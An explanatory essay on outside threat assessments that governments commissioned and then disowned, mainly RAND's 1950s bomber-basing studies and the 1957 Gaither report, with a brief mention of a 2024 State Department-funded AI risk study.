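# Outside threat assessments that governments commissioned and then disowned, from RAND to AI risk reports

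## Why governments ask outsiders to assess a danger, and how they disown the answer

Governments regularly pay outsiders to judge how serious a danger is, and then decline to endorse their findings. In November 1957 a panel of scientists, businessmen and military men told President Dwight Eisenhower that the United States could not protect its people from a Soviet nuclear attack. He thanked them for a "marvelous piece of work", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), but later set aside most of their advice. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) warned the State Department, which had paid for the study, that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) was creating risks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. A notice on its first page says that the authors' views "do not reflect the views of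 the United States Department of State".

Both are commissioned assessments, which are studies of a danger that a government or other sponsor requests and pays for but outsiders write. A sponsor disowns an assessment by withholding or withdrawing its backing, through anything from a one-line printed disclaimer to a formal retraction.

### Why a government goes outside

Officials responsible for a danger often don't know enough about it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) gives this as one reason Congress creates temporary advisory bodies, which can gather more expertise than the legislature has at hand and spend longer on a hard question than legislators can. Presidents also seek outside expertise. *Eisenhower and the Gaither Report* (1997), a history of the 1957 panel, shows that Eisenhower used experts from several professions to supplement his official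 advisers. It also concludes that the panel's members relied on their preconceptions as much as on the evidence they examined.

A president may also want a second opinion on the government itself. In an interview for the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1969), a White House aide described outside task forces as a way to get "a good objective report" on what the departments were doing. The federal government was then spending nearly $200 billion a year, and eleven departments and agencies had programs in education alone, so no president could keep track of it all by asking each one to report on its own work.

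Governments also commission outside assessments for political cover. Most congressional commissions are nonpartisan or bipartisan, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this can make an unwelcome finding easier for both parties to accept. The main complaint against commissions is that Congress uses them for this cover, handing off difficult decisions and then mostly ignoring the recommendations.

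Delay is harder to prove as a motive, because outsiders can't easily tell a slow response from a careful one. After the November 1957 meeting, the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defense policy, gave the departments until December 15 to comment on the panel's report. The council discussed their replies twice in January and then, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, called for a series of further reports throughout 1958. A critic could say the council was using paperwork to bury the report, but a conscientious staff would handle an expensive proposal in roughly the same way.

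These motives affect whether a sponsor wants the finished report published. A sponsor that wanted cover needs a text it can publish, but publication may hurt a president who wanted a private check on the armed forces, however good the report is.

### Who picks the authors, opens the files and releases the text

The sponsor's choice of arrangement settles much of this in advance. Under a standing contract, the sponsor pays the same organization year after year. The best-known example is RAND, the research corporation that worked for the US Air Force from the 1940s. The contractor hires its own staff, who have time to obtain security clearances and become familiar with the sponsor's files. In exchange, the sponsor usually has a large say in who reads the results.

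JASON, a group of scientists who advise US agencies on technical questions, is unusually independent. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) reported that JASON insists on selecting its own members so that an administration cannot fill the panel with political allies. However, JASON does not control whether its studies are published, and most remain classified or restricted.

An ad hoc panel exists to answer a single question. The sponsor picks the leaders, decides which secrets they may see, and receives the report. More than ninety people took part in the 1957 study, including advisers and staff, but only some of the panel's members had access to the most sensitive intelligence. The State Department quotes their explanation that this material "influenced our final judgments", so a reader without clearance could not fully check how the panel had reached its conclusions. Most readers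 could not see the text either. In early January 1958, according to the LBJ Presidential Library's *1958 Chronology* (2025), the White House was refusing to give a copy, or even specific excerpts, to a Senate subcommittee investigating the country's missile programs.

A statutory commission is harder for a president to suppress, because Congress creates it by law. The Congressional Research Service counts over 170 congressional commissions since 1989, a minority of them set up only to commemorate a person or an event. It defines a congressional commission as a temporary advisory body that reports to Congress and has some or all of its members appointed by members of Congress. Many also report to the president. Commissions that the executive branch sets up typically report only to the president or an agency head, so one office can withhold the document. Congress sets each commission's powers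 separately, so access to secret material varies.

Hiring a small consultancy is the loosest of the four arrangements. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reported that the 2024 AI study was done under a $250,000 contract with Gladstone AI, a company of four people. Gladstone had briefed the State Department bureau before the bureau invited bids, so the company helped create the demand for its own work. The firm supplied the authors, who drew on conversations with over 200 people in governments, cloud companies and AI laboratories, and the study came out under the firm's name. A sponsor in that position has little control over the text once the contract is done, but it can easily make sure that nobody mistakes the text for policy.

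### From a printed notice to a withdrawn endorsement

The disclaimer, a printed statement that a report does not represent the sponsor's views, is the weakest form of disowning, and often it isn't disowning. US defense contracts can require one. The model wording is in DFARS's *Acknowledgment of Support and Disclaimer* (1995), part of the Pentagon's purchasing rules and still in force in 2026. Where the clause applies, the contractor must state in everything it publishes from the work, except articles in scientific journals, that the opinions are the authors' own and "do not necessarily reflect the views" of the agency. The Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Acknowledgement of Support and Disclaimer* (2022) sets out a nearly identical clause for the Department of Veterans Affairs.

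Neither clause depends on whether the agency liked the report. The contract sets the disclaimer's wording before the report is written, so the disclaimer is weak evidence of what the agency thought. If an agency prints the notice on every outside study, the notice will appear whether the agency agrees or disagrees, and seeing it shouldn't change a reader's estimate of which is true.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues reviewed a study of reactor accidents for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their review opens with a disclaimer in which the government declines all responsibility for the report's accuracy or usefulness, but the commission accepted the findings and changed its policy because of them.

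The notice on the 2024 AI study has "do not reflect" where the Pentagon's model has "do not necessarily reflect". Read literally, that asserts disagreement, but one missing adverb is weak evidence. The department did not answer several requests for comment from TIME, and in June 2024 it told The Washington Times (2024) that its efforts to understand AI research and development were ongoing. Although the department had declined to back the study, neither its silence nor that reply amounts to a rejection.

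Withholding a report is a stronger step, since it keeps people from reading it. It still leaves the sponsor's opinion unclear, because a government may keep a report secret precisely because it believes the contents. When the National Security Council argued in January 1958 over releasing the previous year's report, Vice President Richard Nixon saw no particular problem with releasing the recommendations, most of which had already appeared in *The Washington Post*. But he thought it dangerous to publish the panel's dates for when the Soviet threat would grow, because of the effect on allies. The New York Times (1973) asked for the report under new classification rules, was refused in October 1972, and won on appeal the following January, more than fifteen years after the panel had briefed Eisenhower.

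In an open rejection, the sponsor, or an official who can speak for it, says the assessment is wrong. This is better evidence of disagreement than a missing publication date, but the rejection is often partial. An official can accept that a danger exists and still refuse the proposed remedy because of its cost. Later accounts tend to simplify this into a warning that nobody believed.

A sponsor can also end the relationship. In 2019 Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, refused to renew his office's sponsorship of JASON. According to the Federation of American Scientists, another agency took the group over for a time, and Congress then directed the Pentagon to keep using it. Ending a contract affects a group's future work but not its past findings. The disagreement between Griffin's office and Congress also illustrates that a government is rarely one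 sponsor with one opinion.

The strongest way for a government to disown a report is to formally withdraw its endorsement. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission praised the Reactor Safety Study, an estimate of how likely reactor accidents were, as "a soundly based and impressive work". In January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission "withdraws any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's Executive Summary. The commission added that it no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of an accident as reliable. From then on its staff could send out copies only together with the critical review. The repudiation was only partial, since the commission told its staff to keep using the parts backed by adequate data and supported wider use of the method.

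The steps are ordered by how much each reveals about the sponsor's judgment, not by how much harm it does. A report locked in a safe for fifteen years probably loses more influence than one whose summary is publicly retracted.

### What could happen and what probably will

In the United States, an outside assessment of a foreign danger usually has an official rival, the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which is the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question. Its agreed wording can understate disagreements among the agencies. The Director of Central Intelligence gave the data behind an NIE on Soviet forces to a group of outsiders, Team B, which produced *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). Some members of Team B complained that disagreements had been understated in this way. They suspected the civilian agencies, which controlled the language, of toning down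 the pessimism of military intelligence.

An outside report and an NIE can disagree and both be correct if they estimate different things. A capability estimate covers what an adversary or a technology could do, while a likelihood estimate covers what it will probably do. For example, a state might have a factory that could build 100 missiles a year, but its leaders plan to build 10. The capability estimate is 100 and the best single forecast is 10. If an analyst gives a 5 percent chance that the leaders run the factory at full capacity and a 95 percent chance that they keep to the plan, the expected number is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10, or 14.5.

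Worst-case analysis means planning for the most dangerous outcome that the evidence does not rule out, so a worst-case planner in this example prepares for 100. That can be sensible if being unprepared would mean destruction and preparing is cheap. It becomes a mistake when a reader takes the 100 for a forecast or when nobody counts the cost of preparing. George Runkle, a US Army historian writing in the Army War College's War Room, treats the 1957 report as a model of worst-case planning because the panel used the most pessimistic intelligence estimates available.

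The distinction also determines how to judge an estimate afterwards. If the state builds 10 missiles, the forecast of 10 was right, but that doesn't make the estimate of 100 false. To refute it, someone would have to show that the factory could never have built that many. Authors who claim only that something could happen are therefore hard to prove wrong, and readers should ask them for a probability.

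Intention is another separate matter. Team B set out to judge what the Soviet leaders were striving for "without trying to assess their chances of success". In the example, this would mean finding that the leaders want 1,000 missiles without asking whether the factory could make them. Such a finding may be true and important, but it gives a defense planner no number to work with.

### Four questions for every case

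The same four questions apply to each of the reports that governments disowned:

- Was the danger real?
- Was the timing right?
- Was the remedy sound?
- Did the report change anything?

Later evidence may vindicate some of a report's claims and not others, so each claim has to be judged separately. In War Room, Runkle calls the 1957 panel's assumptions about the size of Soviet forces fantastical, but credits the panel with foreseeing that 1961 to 1963 could be a critical period. The crises over Berlin and Cuba fell in those years. Someone could therefore make the panel look right or wrong by choosing which claim to quote.

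An assessment counts as influential only if it had a traceable effect on a decision, not if a later policy merely resembles its advice. Historians also disagree about how much influence the 1957 panel had. According to History.com's *This Day In History*, Eisenhower increased funding for long-range missiles and civil defense but ignored most of the other recommendations. The publisher of Snead's *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War* credits the panel's advice with increases in defense spending and the growth of the nuclear arsenal. Runkle says the government moved fastest on measures already in progress, such as keeping more bombers on alert. If he is right, some of what looks like the panel's influence would have happened without it.

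The cases that follow are a skewed sample. They are reports that people remembered, usually because the warning came true, proved badly wrong or caused a row. The sample omits assessments that sponsors quietly adopted or permanently shelved. The share of these reports that proved right therefore can't be used to estimate how often disowned warnings prove right in general.

Not all the cases fit the definition neatly. The Atomic Energy Commission, which began the Reactor Safety Study, described it to Congress as in-house. The Club of Rome, a private group, commissioned *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of what unchecked growth would do to the world economy, and no government sponsored it. The study serves as a comparison because governments could attack or ignore its warning but had not asked for it.

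## RAND's nuclear studies and the Air Force, 1950 to 1959

RAND began because the Air Force wanted to keep working with the scientists who had helped it in the Second World War. General Henry Arnold, the wartime commander of the Army Air Forces, planned it in October 1945 with engineers from the Douglas Aircraft Company, and by March 1946 it was running as a division of Douglas. The arrangement suited neither party for long, because Douglas was housing the Air Force's advisers while trying to sell it aircraft. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation with a loan from the Ford Foundation, though the Air Force paid for most of its work until 1962. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, describes researchers who thought of RAND as "a university without students" and fiercely guarded its independence.

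The contract promised the Air Force "independent objective analyses", and RAND's own history of the partnership mentions wide access to the service's operations, technology, intelligence and plans. In 1962, Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert tried to rein RAND in while Congress was pressing the service to spend less on consultants. RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, told him that he could either give RAND what it wanted or close it down. Zuckert's deputy complained that he had "a gun at our head" and gave way.

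RAND had limited freedom to publish its studies. *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) was a secret report on the vulnerability of American bombers, with a notice on its cover against quoting or reproducing it without permission. An analyst who thought the Air Force was making a dangerous mistake could usually tell only the government.

### How a systems analysis works

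RAND specialized in systems analysis, a way of comparing whole forces (aircraft, bases, tankers and defenses) before anyone had built them. It developed from wartime operations research, in which mathematicians worked out how to get better results from bombers and other equipment. Those methods assumed fixed conditions, and RAND wanted ones that could handle change.

An analysis starts from an objective, such as destroying a given set of targets. Objectives are hard to choose well, and the analyst has to ask what purpose a stated goal serves. *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (Wohlstetter, 1958) gives the example of air bases. The Air Force asked contractors to put the buildings close together, within fire-safety limits, to save on roads and plumbing. A contractor who did this well would also have designed a base that one atomic bomb could wreck.

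The analyst next chooses which alternatives to compare. If a bomber has ten features and each can take four values, there are 4¹⁰ possible designs, or just over a million, so the analyst has to discard most of them by judgment. For the rest, the analyst models what each force would cost to buy and run and how many aircraft it would lose, then includes the cost of replacing the expected losses.

The analyst can then compare forces in either of two ways. One is to hold the job fixed and look for the cheapest force that does it, and the other is to hold the budget fixed and look for the force that does the most damage. The last step is to change the assumptions, above all those about the enemy, and see whether the ranking changes.

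Wohlstetter thought the arithmetic in a systems analysis mattered less than asking a useful question and interpreting the answer. He admitted that many complaints about the assumptions in these studies were well founded, but he argued that a systems analysis states its assumptions where critics can find them, while ordinary staff decisions depend on unwritten ones.

### Paxson's bombers

RAND's first large systems analysis chose the wrong objective. Edwin Paxson led the study, which asked how best to bomb the Soviet Union, and his team finished it under great pressure after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. According to Hounshell, the team made calculations for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. They favored a large fleet of cheap turboprops, propeller aircraft that were slower than jets but used less fuel, because these would do the most damage for the money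 even if Soviet fighters shot down more of them.

The Air Force rejected Paxson's analysis. Pilots ran the service, and they wanted jets that flew high and fast. They also had a serious objection, that the calculation counted the cost of aircraft but not the lives of their crews. A computer can minimize almost any quantity, but somebody has to choose which one, a difficulty that RAND's staff came to call the "specification problem". The officers disagreed with Paxson's choice, so they did not need to find an error in his arithmetic.

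### Where to keep the bombers

In 1951 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff, asked RAND about bases for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. RAND gave the job to Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who had managed research for a maker of prefabricated houses. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) gave the full answer. The report is usually known by its RAND number, R-266. Histories of RAND focus on it so heavily that Hounshell compares them to describing an elephant from its tail.

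The plan for 1956 depended on about 1,600 B-47 jets, including reconnaissance versions. These could hit a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return, but the nearest American bases were 3,300 miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. So the Air Force intended to keep most of the B-47s in the United States in peacetime and move them to bases overseas when war began. But Soviet medium bombers would be able to reach all of the overseas operating bases, and light bombers would be able to reach a third of them.

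The team compared four ways of basing the force:

- advanced overseas bases, close to Soviet territory, where bombers would return after each strike
- intermediate overseas bases, farther back
- bases in the United States, with tankers refueling the bombers in the air
- bases in the United States, with short stops overseas to refuel on the ground

The costs depended on a base's distance from its targets, from the best places to cross Soviet defenses, from American supplies, and from the airfields that Soviet bombers would use to attack it. Being close to the targets and crossing points lowered the costs, but being close to the Soviet airfields raised them.

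The study assumed that the Soviet Union would strike first. Given the defenses planned for 1956, a mass attack aiming 120 atomic bombs at SAC's bases in the United States could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers. Enough warning for crews to fly their aircraft away would cut the loss to under 20 percent. Crews at most overseas bases would not have time to do this, and moving back to intermediate bases would barely help because one atomic bomb could destroy most of the aircraft on an ordinary airfield.

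The figures below illustrate this with the cost of destroying the same set of Soviet industrial targets. They are for three years, in billions of dollars, after subtracting the value of what the Air Force already owned.

| Basing system | 30 Soviet bombs aimed at SAC | 120 bombs | 240 bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bases, refueling on the ground overseas | 18.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 |
| US bases, refueling in the air | 36.0 | 41.8 | 59.6 |
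| Advanced overseas bases, with better defenses | 28.4 | 42.5 | 59.8 |

In the middle column, the overseas system needs 2,793 bombers, of which 1,020 fly the missions, 273 replace those shot down and 1,500 replace those destroyed on the ground. The bombers cost $27.4 billion, and the tankers, bases and defenses $19.7 billion. Subtracting $4.6 billion for what the Air Force already had leaves $42.5 billion.

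The ground-refueled system needs 1,625 bombers, 1,230 to fly and 395 to replace those lost on the ground. In the overseas system, more than half of the fleet would be needed only to replace ground losses. The ground-refueled system's bombers cost $15.9 billion, and its refueling bases, tankers and defenses cost $10.5 billion. After subtracting $4.1 billion, the total is $22.3 billion, and the overseas system costs 1.9 times as much.

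Some of the assumptions favored the system that came out best. In the 240-bomb case, the Soviet Union gets two strikes for every one by the overseas system, a handicap the other two systems do not have. Most of the calculations also covered only industrial targets, and Wohlstetter and colleagues conceded that overseas bases would be better for strikes meant to slow an advancing army. They wrote that they had "no reliable knowledge" of what Soviet forces would be able to do in 1956.

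But most of these doubts do not undermine the recommendation. Ground refueling is the cheapest option even in an attack with 30 bombs. RAND also found that refueling stations cost much less than full operating bases even when the danger of attack is ignored, so the Air Force could have adopted the plan to save money even if it believed that Moscow would never attack.

### What the Air Force adopted

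General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked for faster work in 1952. The team finished a first version in 1953 and spent months presenting it to the Air Staff and the commands, but many officers resisted the conclusions. An Air Staff committee delivered its own analysis of the study that September. By the end of the year the Air Force had accepted the main point and was planning to fight from bases in the United States. R-266, published in April 1954, therefore called the plan it criticized the "formerly programmed" system.

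It is less clear how much of this RAND caused. R-266 attributes the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile of nuclear weapons, and the Air Force already planned to operate its heavy bombers in roughly the way the study recommended. The briefings probably settled an argument that had already begun. Wohlstetter's team also made its advice easier to accept than Paxson had. It took the Air Force's choice of bomber as given, used the overseas sites the Air Force had already planned, and required an acceptable chance of survival for the crews in its calculations. R-266 still carries the usual disclaimer, though the Air Force was adopting the study's main recommendation at the time.

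The remedy was also short-lived. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the defenses recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a long-range missile that arrived with almost no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might be able to build such a missile by the end of the decade.

RAND's 1956 report addressed this threat and described weaknesses the Air Force had not fixed. The radar network had large gaps, and SAC reacted too slowly to save its aircraft even with warning. A surprise attack could prevent any large retaliation. The Air Force had plans to address most of these weaknesses, but RAND judged that it was not doing enough about any of them. RAND proposed some fifty measures, including better radar cover to the south, faster alerts, spare airfields, and shelters for aircraft and crews. The whole program would cost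 about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defense, and less than $60 million of that was urgent.

The Air Force eventually adopted many of these measures, some slowly. One was "fail-safe", under which bombers take off on an uncertain warning, fly to a set point and turn back unless explicitly ordered to continue. This let SAC protect its aircraft without first deciding whether the warning was real.

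### The Senate bans surrender studies

RAND's worst public trouble in the 1950s came from an unclassified history book, Paul Kecskemeti's *Strategic Surrender* (1958). The book examined the politics of victory and defeat since the end of the First World War and how nuclear weapons might change them. Kecskemeti argued that under some conditions the threat of attack alone could make a country surrender. He also urged Americans to reconsider their dislike of compromise and their faith in extreme solutions. He did not propose that the United States surrender or plan how it would do so.

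In August 1958 the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* reported that the Pentagon was paying for a study of when the United States should surrender in a nuclear war. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, had the article printed in the Congressional Record, mainly to argue that Eisenhower was neglecting the country's defenses. Senator Richard Russell of Georgia was more concerned about the idea of surrender and proposed an amendment to a spending bill. The amendment, reproduced in American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004), prohibited paying anyone to study or plan "how or in what circumstances the Government of the United States should surrender" and cut off the salary of any official who proposed or commissioned such work.

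The Senate passed the amendment by 88 votes to 2, and the House later agreed. Time magazine called the controversy the year's silliest issue. Several senators said the ban was unnecessary but voted for it because opposing it could look like support for surrender. Senator John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky, who opposed it, asked whether it would cover a case like the American surrender of Corregidor in 1942.

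Eisenhower's press secretary said that no public money had gone into studying how or when the United States might surrender, while the Pentagon defended Kecskemeti's book as research into what might make America's enemies give up.

Accounts also differ over whether a surrender study existed. American Diplomacy concludes that it did not and that Russell was solving an imaginary problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More About Strategic Surrender*, published that November, argues that people had confused the RAND book with a separate Pentagon study, then assumed no such study existed because the book did not fit the description. The magazine's account is probably closer to the truth. According to press reports at the time, a defense official told senators that part of a wider study of all-out war dealt with conditions in which surrender might be an option.

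Senators disowned Kecskemeti's study, but its sponsor, the Air Force, went on employing RAND, and American Diplomacy describes the law as having had no consequences. The vote is better evidence of what senators were afraid to be seen opposing than of any fault in Kecskemeti's argument.

### The vulnerability argument in public

A few months later Wohlstetter published an unclassified version of his case. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. The panel that briefed Eisenhower in 1957 had also examined the vulnerability of the bombers, but its report was secret. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has called Wohlstetter's article probably the most important in the history of American strategic thought.

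Wohlstetter disputed the belief, held by many politicians and commentators, that nuclear war had become almost impossible because both sides had hydrogen bombs. He argued that to deter an attack, a force also has to operate safely in peacetime, survive a first strike, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through its defenses and destroy the targets.

The losses at these stages compound. Suppose a country has 1,000 bombers and a quarter survive the first strike. If orders reach four-fifths of the survivors and half of those get past the defenses, 100 arrive. Judging the deterrent by the number of bombers before the attack would overrate it tenfold.

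The main objection to this work is that RAND modeled what Soviet forces could do and neglected whether Soviet leaders would attack. The attacks in R-266 were possible but desperate. The TU-4, expected to be the main Soviet long-range bomber in 1956, could not reach the American bases and return without refueling, so many crews might have been on one-way missions. Soviet leaders would also have had to risk their country on surprising dozens of bases at nearly the same time.

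In the 1956 report, RAND's analysts argued that a deterrent must survive even an unlikely attack, and stated that they did not think one was imminent. In November 1941 American officers doubted that Japan would risk war. Japanese planners had been debating whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, and they went ahead even though most of them took the gloomier view. RAND added that weakness can itself change an enemy's intentions. If a large American force could win by striking first but could not survive being struck, Soviet leaders in a crisis would have a strong reason to attack before it did.

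This is a good argument for protecting the bombers, especially at 5 percent of the budget. It is less helpful for deciding how much more to spend, because that depends on how likely an attack is, and RAND gave no probability. The Pearl Harbor comparison is also limited, because Japan's leaders did not expect surviving American forces to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Others used the article to argue for a bigger force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a February 1959 commentary, agreed that the United States could count only on the forces that survived an attack, and concluded that its deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming". The 1956 report, however, had said that matching the Soviet Union plane for plane was, strictly speaking, irrelevant to deterrence, and that enlarging an unprotected force would not make up for its lack of protection. Wohlstetter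 also had to deny that he wanted to withdraw everything to the United States. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, a 1960 reply to a critic, he called overseas bases "indispensable", and the system he had recommended in 1954 depended on them.

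## The Gaither report and the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

A little over a year before Wohlstetter published his article, Eisenhower heard much the same argument about the bombers from a panel whose main job was to study civil defense. People soon called its work the Gaither report, after the panel's first director. The panel never forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, though later accounts often merge its report with the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have many more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The famous forecasts came from the intelligence agencies, and politicians publicized them.

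### From shelters to the whole nuclear balance

On April 4, 1957, the National Security Council ordered several studies related to a possible federal shelter program. It gave one to a new Security Resources Panel, under the science advisers to the Office of Defense Mobilization, the agency that planned for running the country in wartime. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976) reprints the panel's report, including its instructions. The panel had to compare "active" defenses, such as anti-aircraft missiles, with "passive" ones, such as shelters, and judge which would protect civilians best for the money. The council also wanted it to study how well American nuclear forces deterred an attack, and how a large shift in defense programs would affect the economy and politics.

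Because the panel had been asked about deterrence, it could consider much more than shelters. Its members reasoned that preventing a war would protect city dwellers better than anything else, so money for protecting civilians was best spent on keeping the bombers safe.

H. Rowan Gaither, who chaired the Ford Foundation's board and sat on RAND's, began assembling the panel in May. He fell ill in September, and Robert Sprague, the chairman of an electronics company, took over as director. Gaither later returned as an adviser. The ninety-odd participants included engineers from Bell Telephone Laboratories, professors, bankers, retired commanders and a few serving officers. RAND supplied the technical adviser. The panel decided early on to review other groups' existing studies rather than invent anything new, and it questioned many of the people who had produced them.

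Later accounts credit much of the drafting to Paul Nitze, a former State Department official. He had led the work on NSC 68, the 1950 paper that called for rearmament, and would join Team B in 1976. The report does not name a drafter and lists Nitze as one of many project members. The ten men of the steering committee, to which he did not belong, took full responsibility for the text.

### What the panel argued

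The Security Resources Panel (1957) argued that existing and planned air defenses would give civilians little protection against bombers that flew low or jammed American radar, and that shelter programs would give them no significant protection. It concluded that the country's safety depended on the Strategic Air Command's ability to retaliate. But in a period of low tension, when SAC's crews were not on alert, a surprise bomber attack could catch most of its aircraft on the ground. Soviet ICBMs would make this worse because the United States had no system to warn of them.

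The panel wrote that it had found "no evidence" since 1945 to refute the view that Soviet intentions were expansionist. This wording put the burden of proof on anyone with a more reassuring view. The panel then compared the two countries' capabilities, but never estimated how likely an attack was.

An appendix divided the future into four periods, on the assumption that American programs did not change:

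- Until 1959 or early 1960, either side could nearly disarm the other's long-range bombers by surprise.
- From then until 1961 or 1962, the Soviet Union would probably have a significant number of ICBMs, while the United States would probably have neither a comparable force nor any warning of an attack. SAC could be "completely vulnerable".
- From 1961 or 1962 until the early 1970s, both sides would have many more missiles, and an attack could be decisive against a country without fallout shelters.
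- After that, an endless technical race could produce an "extremely unstable equilibrium".

"The next two years seem to us critical," the panel wrote. The lack of a catastrophe in 1960 does not refute this timetable, because it was conditional and the United States could have averted a real danger by protecting its bombers in time. The forecast about Soviet missiles is easier to test, since it did not depend on what Washington did.

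The panel ranked its proposals by value for money. The top group included a faster alert that could get perhaps 500 bombers into the air before an attack arrived, better radar, wider dispersal, blast-resistant shelters for aircraft, and missiles to defend the bases. The panel also wanted to raise the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 600, intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240, and missile submarines due by 1965 from 6 to 18. It rated measures to protect civilians, including a nationwide fallout shelter program, as "somewhat lower than highest value".

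| Fiscal year | Top group | Protecting civilians | Federal surplus or deficit after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 2.87 | 1.86 | −1.73 |
| 1960 | 4.56 | 4.38 | −4.24 |
| 1961 | 5.04 | 6.88 | −5.32 |
| 1962 | 3.65 | 6.01 | −1.16 |
| 1963 | 2.97 | 6.00 | +1.53 |
| Five years | 19.09 | 25.13 | −10.92 |

The last column assumes that the economy grew by 3.5 percent a year without a recession and that the rest of the defense budget stayed at $38 billion. On those assumptions, existing taxes would just cover the top group, and the measures for civilians would cause the deficit.

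To assess shelters, the panel considered an attack in which 2,500 megatons reached their targets. Without protection, about half the population would be casualties. Fallout shelters would save nearly half of these people, perhaps fifty million in some kinds of attack, for about $25 billion. Blast shelters might cut casualties to about 10 percent of the population but would cost another $20 to $30 billion, and the panel wanted more research before anyone built them.

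The panel took its view of Soviet strength from the government. Allen Dulles (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, compared the report with what he had told a Senate subcommittee in November. He found that he had already made all of its significant statements about Soviet capabilities himself, with a few exceptions, some of them still classified.

### Eisenhower's reply

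*Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), published by the State Department, records the preview Gaither gave Eisenhower on November 4. Eisenhower replied that American strategic forces were probably stronger than the group had implied. He said overseas bases let him disperse the bombers and threaten the Soviet Union from many directions. He thought aircraft would remain the main weapon for another five years, and that the United States could deliver the greater blow during that time. He expected the critical period to come at the end of those five years, later than the panel did.

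He agreed that the bombers needed more dispersal and complained that it was going slowly. He was inclined to think that any money for defense should go into protecting the striking forces, and he ranked shelters "rather low". He did not see how the country could survive as an organized society if an attack destroyed half its cities and industry. The panel had also put the bombers ahead of the shelters, so his view was closer to its ranking than the later story of a rejected report suggests.

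John McCloy, chairman of the Chase Manhattan Bank and one of the panel's advisers, told Eisenhower that shelters would cost about $100 for each life they might save. He seems to have been thinking of the cost for each person sheltered. At $25 billion, the shelters would cost $125 for each of the 200 million people the panel expected to protect, but $500 for each life if they saved fifty million.

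Eisenhower did not want to govern by crisis, and he was more worried about how long a democracy could keep up the effort. He said Americans would carry a heavy load for a couple of years, but it was very hard to get them to accept one with no end in sight.

The full council heard the panel on November 7. According to the State Department's minutes, Eisenhower asked how much of the national output the public would give up and whether the panel wanted to bring back economic controls. He warned against both panic and complacency. He said that if the people in the room were sitting in the Kremlin, they would probably adopt the whole program regardless of its effect on their people.

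He then asked John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state and Allen Dulles's brother, about the allies. Dulles said that if Americans built shelters while the British and French could not, the United States could "write off" its European allies. He also argued that military strength did not settle the wider contest, because the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was at its height. But he endorsed the panel's main point, that the country had to keep a deterrent at all costs.

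At the end, Eisenhower said it would be interesting to see how long the morning's business could stay secret, and thanked the panel warmly. His thanks were probably sincere, since he had suggested on November 4 that the group stay together to review the subject from time to time. But he had also told its members directly where he disagreed.

A smaller group then went to his office, where Sprague gave them information too sensitive for the full meeting. He had learned from SAC headquarters how few bombers could have taken off within the likely warning time on a recent day when the command was not on alert. He said that SAC had made improvements since then but that the weakness still needed urgent correction. The minutes record one question, from Secretary Dulles, and no further discussion.

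### What the council adopted, deferred and refused

The departments sent in their comments in December, and the council debated the shelters on January 16, 1958. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records Leo Hoegh, the federal civil defense administrator, arguing for them. He put the cost at $22.5 billion, or $125 a person, which he compared to a year's car insurance. He also argued that a country's threats to retaliate would be more believable if it could survive an attack.

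Secretary Dulles answered that a nation could not easily keep up an offensive and a defensive mood at the same time, and that "burrowing into the ground" would weaken its will. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy doubted that city taxpayers would pay for shelters that did not protect cities from blast. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested that if shelters did deter the Soviet Union, it might attack before Americans had finished them. Nixon asked his colleagues to suppose that 40 million people would die with shelters and 60 million without them, and he thought the United States would be finished either way.

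Most of these arguments were about psychology, and nobody offered much evidence for them. Nixon's argument also left out the lives the shelters would save, twenty million by his own figures. James Killian, the president's science adviser, pointed out that fallout shelters could help a city if the bombs fell outside it, for example on a SAC base.

The Budget Bureau's charts showed that the government could afford the panel's top group of proposals and still run a surplus over five years, but that adding shelters would produce a $19 billion deficit. Eisenhower remarked that military programs always cost more in their later years than anyone had estimated. But the council recorded that cost was not "the determining element" in its decision, and Raymond Saulnier, the president's chief economic adviser, told it that the economy could bear the burden.

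The council refused to start the nationwide shelter program. It accepted fallout protection as a "concept" in civil defense policy, but put off action until a committee reported in March on research, public information and shelters in new federal buildings. It gave priority to retaliatory forces and active defenses, as the panel had.

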